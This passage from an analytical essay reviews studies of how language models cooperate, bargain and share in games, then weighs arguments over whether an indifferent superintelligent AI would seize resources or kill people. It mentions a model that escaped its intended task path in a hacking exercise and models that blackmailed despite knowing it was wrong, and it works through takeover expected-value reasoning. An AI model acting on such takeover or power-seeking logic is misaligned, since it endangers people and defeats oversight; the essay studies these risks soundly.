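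A model can also cooperate often because it doesn't adjust to its situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models when they kept the same partner and when their partners changed. People cooperated 56% of the time with the same partner and 29% with changing ones, which makes sense because a new partner cannot return earlier cooperation. The Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, perhaps because it was kinder than people or because it didn't take the difference into account.

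Models sometimes fail to help even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) assigned tasks to ten copies of the same model, and the tasks required information held by other copies. The copies lost nothing by sending information, and the researchers instructed every copy to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16).

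A model might perform poorly because it could not do the task or because it did not share information. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues had software answer every request for information, and o3's score rose to 95%. When the software made the requests and the model had to answer them, o3 scored 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99%. So o3 could do its own part but often did not help the others do theirs.

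The explanation is less clear for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version but scored only 17% when software made the requests. Whether it shared may have depended on how it received the requests. The models that had been withholding information did better when they received a small payment for sharing. This suggests that they had given too little weight to the group's success, even though their instructions made it the goal.

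### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

Most of these experiments only compare more capable models with less capable ones, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had them deal with each other. For one week in December 2025, Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

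On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and it paid $2.45 less when buying. These are substantial differences for items with a median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. People may therefore fail to notice when a more capable AI takes advantage of the one acting for them.

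A stronger model also had an advantage in simulated supply contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI buyers and sellers agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, but the seller did not. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the less capable GPT-5-mini divided the gains from trade.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
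|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.2 got the larger share in both roles. When it was the seller, it also held out for longer before agreeing.

Capability mattered less between models from different developers. Alibaba's leading model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Instructions mattered more than either capability or developer. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67%, depending on the cost of delay stated in the prompt for each side.

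A weaker model can also lose through its own mistakes. When the least capable models in the study bargained with copies of themselves, 19% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although their instructions were to reject such contracts. None of the most capable models' negotiations with their own copies ended this way.

Trusting other models can also lower a model's score. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five models announced what they would do before choosing. A Llama model averaged 0.82 points when playing with four GPT models, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude models, the Llama model averaged only 0.02, while the Claude models averaged 2.62. Llama seems to have treated the others' announcements as commitments. Claude and GPT models scored the same when they played together. According to the paper, these gaps depend on the structure of the game.

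A weaker system can sometimes exploit a stronger one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that trained by playing against GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 17 times its size. The small model received rewards only for its own success, and after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one. But it learned to cooperate when it played against another model that used a strategy like tit-for-tat.

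### What bargaining and games reveal about goals

Opus was doing its job when it got a high price for a bicycle, just as a good lawyer tries to get the best terms for her client even if the other side has a bad lawyer. An agent that gave away its client's money out of sympathy for the buyer might be benevolent toward the buyer, but it would be failing its client. *Project Deal* therefore shows that capability brings an advantage, but it gives little evidence about whether Opus cared about the people on the other side.

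How far an agent will go for its client is better evidence. A lawyer who bargains hard may still refuse to lie or to let a confused opponent sign a ruinous contract. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used private knowledge of a counterpart's limits to get as much as possible from that counterpart. In the paper's experiments on competition, telling agents to behave fairly often didn't stop them from exploiting others when they could gain by it. This is more worrying than a high price for a bicycle, but the agents were pursuing goals that the researchers had given them.

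A change in instructions can also reverse how a model plays. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models produced aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, depending on their instructions. Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with one another, while its cooperative strategies did so 99% of the time. Since the same model produced both kinds of strategy, its play does not reveal its final goal.

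Even without such instructions, different goals can produce the same choices. Suppose a player values each of its own points at 1 and each of its partner's points at w, the weight it gives to the partner's good. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who cooperates, its options are worth:

Cooperate: 3 + 3w

Defect: 5 + 0w

The player cooperates only if w is greater than 2/3. A player that cares half as much about its partner as about itself (w = 1/2) will therefore defect, just like one that doesn't care at all (w = 0). In a repeated game, even a player with w = 0 may cooperate, so neither defection nor cooperation proves whether a player cares about its partner.

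### A better test

A better test would have an AI divide something valuable with a weaker party that cannot retaliate. The AI should not be acting for a client or under instructions to be generous or selfish. The dictator game meets the first requirement. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that researchers treat it as a pure measure of concern for others because the recipient cannot respond to an unfair division. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing.

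To find out whether weakness matters, researchers would also have to vary what the AI knows about the recipient. The table shows invented amounts that three kinds of AI might give away out of $100.

| What the AI cares about | To an equal who can reject the offer | To an equal who cannot | To a weaker party who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own money | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Systems as capable as itself | $50 | $50 | $0 |
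| Anyone | $50 | $50 | $50 |

An AI that always gave $50 of $100 might only be following a habit of equal division learned from human writing. Changing the cost of giving would help rule this out. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the recipient gets only 25 cents for each dollar the AI gives up. An AI following a habit might still give $50, leaving the recipient with $12.50. An AI seeking equal final amounts would give $80, leaving each side with $20. An AI maximizing the total would give nothing, so giving nothing would not prove selfishness in this version.

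Existing dictator games provide only limited evidence of how stronger AI systems treat weaker ones. The recipient is usually just "another player", with no sign of being weaker. In Li and Shirado's experiment, every model gave away between 28% and 50% of the money on average, while people typically give 20% to 30%. This is encouraging, but the money was imaginary, so the models lost nothing by giving it away. Giving also depends on factors unrelated to the recipient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with reasoning gave more when researchers induced something like sadness in them.

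*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer by giving one AI much more power than the others. Four agents share a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, three "peasants" each take up to $30, and then a "king" sees what is left and can take all of it. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. Otherwise, it doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. Each agent earns a point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar that anyone leaves in the pool.

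Suppose the peasants leave $60. If the king takes nothing, it and each peasant earn 15 points from the money left in the pool. If it takes everything, it earns 20 points, a gain of 5, and the peasants lose 15 each, or 45 in total. Even in the last round, a king that valued each peasant's points at more than 1/9 of its own would leave the money alone. The game is therefore much more sensitive to a small amount of benevolence than the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has to value the other's points at more than 2/3 of its own.

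The table shows what happened when different models played as kings.

| Model | Average share of the remaining pool that the king took | Average number of rounds the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 3.8 |
| o3 | 42% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 1 |

When all four agents had equal power, each of these models kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run. Even a selfish king would have gained from making the pool last, so greed alone does not explain the collapse under a king. GPT-4o-mini took almost everything in the first round and lost what it could have earned in the next eleven.

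In the most successful runs, GPT-4o and o3 took little as kings until the last round, then took a large share. Their earlier restraint may therefore have been self-interested. The last round suggests they gave the peasants little or no weight, although they may have misunderstood the payoffs or treated earning points as their task. Borah ran each version of the experiment only five times per model.

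The king and the peasants all ran on the same model, so the peasants were weaker only in power. A less capable counterpart might fare worse. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models typically defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but signs that the other player was similar to them could lead them to cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling models that they were playing against themselves sometimes increased their contributions and sometimes reduced them.

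Even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate with a player that reasons the same way. The two will probably make the same choice, so the selfish player can expect the other to cooperate if it does, and to defect if it defects. A highly capable AI would have less reason to expect this of a person or a much simpler AI, whose decisions might have little in common with its own.

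## How an indifferent and more capable system could endanger people

A highly capable AI that gave no weight to people's welfare might still leave them alone, much as people are indifferent to the moss on most roofs and let it grow. Arguing that it would endanger them takes several more steps, each of which needs a further assumption.

| Step | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| An AI has a final goal that gives people no weight | Its developers fail to make it care about people and don't discover this in time |
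| It pursues instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and protecting itself | It plans ahead, and more resources would serve its goal |
| These goals conflict with what people need to live | It gains more by taking what people need than by leaving it alone or trading for it |
| It wins | It is ahead in the skills that decide the conflict, it can act on the physical world, and people can't stop it in time |

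The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly capable system could be indifferent to people, but not that developers are likely to build one. Developers generally want their systems to treat people well, so they would have to fail at this without noticing. Competition makes such a failure more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if the United States and China race to build the most capable AI, they may neglect safety and lose control of humanity's future to systems far more intelligent than people.

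The second step rests on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's second thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same means. The usual examples are survival, money, energy, information and keeping one's goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Staying switched on is part of any good plan for fetching coffee, so the robot has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a fear of death.

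A robot that only has to fetch one cup would gain little from a second power station, but Yudkowsky expects some AI systems to seek far more resources. He gives two reasons in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. If an AI escaped to the woods and lived quietly off one solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to reach its goal was to build a harder-working one.

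Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve harder problems teaches it to be persistent. In a 2024 hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1-preview model was supposed to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured system, and used it to start a new copy of the computer that output the answer. This shows persistence at a task, which differs from seeking unlimited resources because a persistent system can still stop when the task is done.

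### How the conflict could arise

Seeking power does not always mean taking it from someone else. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the order without reducing the others' power. They would conflict only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way.

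People can't give up everything to an AI, because they need food, water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI could deprive them of these as a side effect of its work. For example, nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AI-run industry used a tenth as much power as Earth absorbs from the sun, and got it from a new source such as nuclear fusion, a rough calculation suggests that the planet would warm by 6 or 7°C, even without more greenhouse gases. That is about 600 times today's energy use. An industry that started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year would reach it in a little over nine years.

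Nate Soares gives more direct reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI might collect all the Sun's light and leave Earth to freeze. It might also burn plants and animals as fuel, although Soares roughly estimates, without having checked, that this would yield only about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight on the same ground. Finally, people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could compete with the first, so an AI could have a reason to act against people even if it had no use for anything they owned.

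### Whether it would win

An AI that expected to lose would have a reason to cooperate or wait. To win, an AI would need to be better than people only at the skills that decide the conflict, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems could copy themselves and become far more numerous than people. They also report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas take time to go through procurement and production.

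That delay could protect people for a while, since an AI that still needed them to run its power stations and chip factories would cut off its own supplies by attacking them.

It would not need to be certain of winning before it tried. Suppose an AI will make a million paperclips if it stays under human control, a trillion if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. If it values every paperclip equally, it does better on average by trying whenever its chance of success is above one in a million:

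p × 1,000,000,000,000 > 1,000,000

If an AI's goal is to make a million paperclips and no more, it gains nothing by taking over. The danger therefore depends on what the AI's goal is and how much is needed to achieve it.

### Ants on a building site

A builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest usually has nothing against ants. They die because their nest is where the foundations have to go. Even if the builder finds ants fascinating, this will not save the nest unless it changes where he builds.

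An AI could endanger people without hating them or thinking their culture worthless. It might know more about Bach than any musicologist and still demolish a concert hall to use the land. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that an AI may neither love you nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI that kept people because it found them interesting would value them somewhat, so it would not be indifferent in the sense meant here.

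The comparison with ants fails in several ways. Unlike ants with a builder, people create the AI, decide how to train it, and at first control the computers it runs on. They can also understand what is happening, make offers and threats, and organise. A building site destroys only one colony, but to threaten human survival, an AI would have to make the whole planet uninhabitable or act against people wherever they lived.

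People would be in a worse position than ants on a building site, because people could switch off the AI or build a rival to it. A builder has no reason to pursue ants that escape, but an AI might treat surviving people as a threat.

### Whether agents that want power will take it

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the argument from instrumental goals to catastrophe is incomplete. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims:

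- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but people often support it with evidence for the first. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

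Thorstad's example shows that an agent can find power useful and still refuse to seize it. But an indifferent AI would lack the concern for others that restrains him. The example therefore does more to challenge the first step, that developers will build an indifferent AI, than to show that such an AI would be safe.

Thorstad challenges that step. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, in that its goals would differ from what people want, but it would hardly be a threat. For the argument to work, the AI must give far too little weight to humanity's loss of control, or want something else enough to outweigh it. Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without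 causing unnecessary harm.

The reply is mildly reassuring because it suggests that developers won't have to spell out every exception to an instruction. But the models in the blackmail experiment described earlier also recognised that blackmail was wrong, and some of them did it anyway.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or continue to any of nine other states. If the agent ranks these ten options at random, shutting down comes first only one time in ten, so most such agents will avoid it.

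Thorstad objects that the result depends on how many states we list. Suppose we add a "Dreamland" of 90 harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, 90% of agents would go to Dreamland, and engineers could make AI safe by telling it about sheep. Counting states also ignores how an agent acquires its preferences. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but someone with an ordinary upbringing does not have a 75% chance of preferring one of them.

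### What the mathematics of power can predict

Tarsney defends a more limited claim about what we could predict of an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals except that it had some and pursued them rationally. He represents this ignorance by choosing the agent's preferences at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about.

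Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads only to outcome X, and the other lets it choose among X, Y and Z. If its preferences are random, it will like Y or Z best two times out of three and take the second door. The rest of the time it will like X best, which it can reach through either door. If it tosses a coin in those cases, it will take the second door five times out of six overall.

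Tarsney proves more generally that if one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival is roughly such an option, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, as if it had been destroyed, but it can also act.

Real choices are rarely so simple, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that in such cases we can't always say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 50% and leaves the other three equally likely. The table shows the chance that each of two agents gets an outcome it likes.

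| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes all but one of the outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one of the outcomes | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome has little to gain from being in any other position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI that could plausibly take control of everything than about one with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agent can't control much.

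The two philosophers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether training will make them safe. His result supports the second step for an AI that is indifferent and close to complete power. Thorstad is right that the result does not show how likely developers are to build such an AI. Tarsney adds that the exact probability may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

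### What it would cost to spare humanity

By leaving us our light, an AI that used the whole Sun would give up only the share that reaches Earth, which Musk put at about half a billionth. His figure follows from simple geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance of 150 million kilometres. The share of sunlight that reaches it is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with a radius equal to the distance:

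πr² / 4πd² = (6,400 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that valued human survival even a billionth as much as everything else it could achieve with the Sun would therefore leave Earth its sunlight.

Yudkowsky replies that a sacrifice being small is not in itself a reason to make it. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his wealth is about $77, but he would not send $77 to every stranger who asked. He could easily spend that amount on something he wanted, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to spend it on a stranger. MIRI's essay makes clear that this is not a criticism of Arnault.

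If an AI gives people a weight of exactly 0, it doesn't matter how little it would lose by sparing them, as in the birds' dialogue about nests. But if the weight is above about half a billionth, the loss is small enough that the AI would spare them, at least if sunlight is all it would lose.

To spare people, an AI might also have to build its factories more slowly to avoid ruining the climate, and this delay could set it back more than the sunlight it gave up. Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimates that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. He thinks killing everyone would increase the resources it eventually controlled by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. These are guesses, but even if they were a thousand times too low, the AI would still lose little by sparing people.

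### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Christiano argues that if sparing people would take so few resources, the important question is whether an AI would care about them even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of them would concern the civilisation that built it.

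He is not very optimistic, because he still thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. In his view, pure indifference is possible but is not the most likely cause. He considers these more likely:

- AI systems at war with one another might seize whatever they needed, because even a few days' advantage could decide who won.
- A relatively weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it had no other way to stop them from interfering.
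- An AI might want something incompatible with our survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

The first two cases show the limits of slight kindness. An AI that valued human survival at a millionth of its other aims would let us keep our sunlight even if that meant giving up 2,000 times as much energy. But it would not accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a war over everything it wanted in order to keep us alive.

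Soares answers that his post is about an AI that does not care at all. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AI good goals. He accepts that an AI is moderately likely to care about something somewhat like humans. But it might satisfy that preference by building an improved copy of humanity, which he would count as killing us.

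Soares and Yudkowsky develop this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of their book. People who love nature might want to edit it, for example by removing parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit us too. Even if it wanted free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

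These examples show that a small amount of caring could go wrong, but not that it usually would. In reply to a similar argument, Christiano has said that someone who is trying to help other creatures, and finds that they hate the help, will normally try something else. An AI that gave even a little weight to what people wanted could ask them, and few would choose editing or nematodes. This reply does not work for an AI that values only some idea of humanity, such as a record of human life or a more agreeable version of us, because our objections would not matter to it.

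Which of these an AI would have depends on its training. Training on people's ratings gives some reason to hope that an AI will attend to what people say they want. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that good behaviour in training may not last once an AI is more intelligent and has many more options. The disagreement is about how values change as capability grows, which nobody has yet been able to observe in a superintelligence.

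### Whether trade would protect people

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive because they were useful. Economists know that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making either widgets or meals, and the AI has a use for both.

| | Widgets per hour | Meals per hour | Widgets given up to make one meal |
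|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI could make 10 widgets in the time it takes to make a meal, so it should be willing to give a human up to 10 widgets for a meal. If they agree on 5, the human ends the hour with 5 widgets instead of 1, and the AI has 5 more than if it had made the meal itself. The AI is better at both jobs, but the human gives up fewer widgets by making a meal, which economists call a comparative advantage.

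An hour of the human's work is therefore worth at most 10 widgets to the AI. But the human also needs land, water and energy to stay alive. If the AI could use the same resources to make 50 widgets an hour, it would lose at least 40 widgets an hour by leaving those resources to the human, even if the human worked for nothing. The AI would still gain more from trading with the human than from ignoring them, but it would gain the most by taking the resources.

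Greater capability could make this worse. If the AI became ten times better at making both widgets and meals, it would still give up 10 widgets to make a meal, so the human's hour would be worth no more than before. But the resources that kept the human alive might now yield 500 widgets.

The usual calculation about trade assumes that both parties will go on existing and working, but MIRI's essay gives the example of horses: after cars arrived, feeding a horse did not always pay. Soares adds that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around, which is a form of benevolence rather than trade. Laws also protect people whose work would not pay for their food, but those laws would not restrain an AI already strong enough to ignore them.

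The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) assumes that an AI gives human welfare no weight and wants resources that people produce, such as zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing leaves the AI best off if nobody responds, but worst off if people punish the theft. The AI will therefore trade as long as people would lose less by punishing theft than by allowing it.

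Thompson then considers cases in which people are in progressively weaker positions. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, it has a reason not to take so much that they leave. If they can't leave, a patient AI will still let them keep part of what they produce, just as a ruler would who expects to collect taxes for many years. If the AI has no lasting interest in people's output, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. It can't steal what they haven't made yet, so it may have to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

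A simple example shows why patience matters. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. The AI can take everything once, after which they starve, or take 40 units every year. If it values each year's takings at δ times those of the year before, the second plan is worth:

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

The yearly takings are worth more than 100 to the AI if δ is above 0.6. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would value them at 400 and let people live, while one with a δ of 0.5 would value them at 80 and take everything at once.

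All of this depends on people producing something that the AI can't get more cheaply without them. If machines on the same land could supply 60 units a year, the AI with a δ of 0.9 would value that plan at 600 units, so its patience would no longer protect people. It would replace them if the machines cost less than 200 units.
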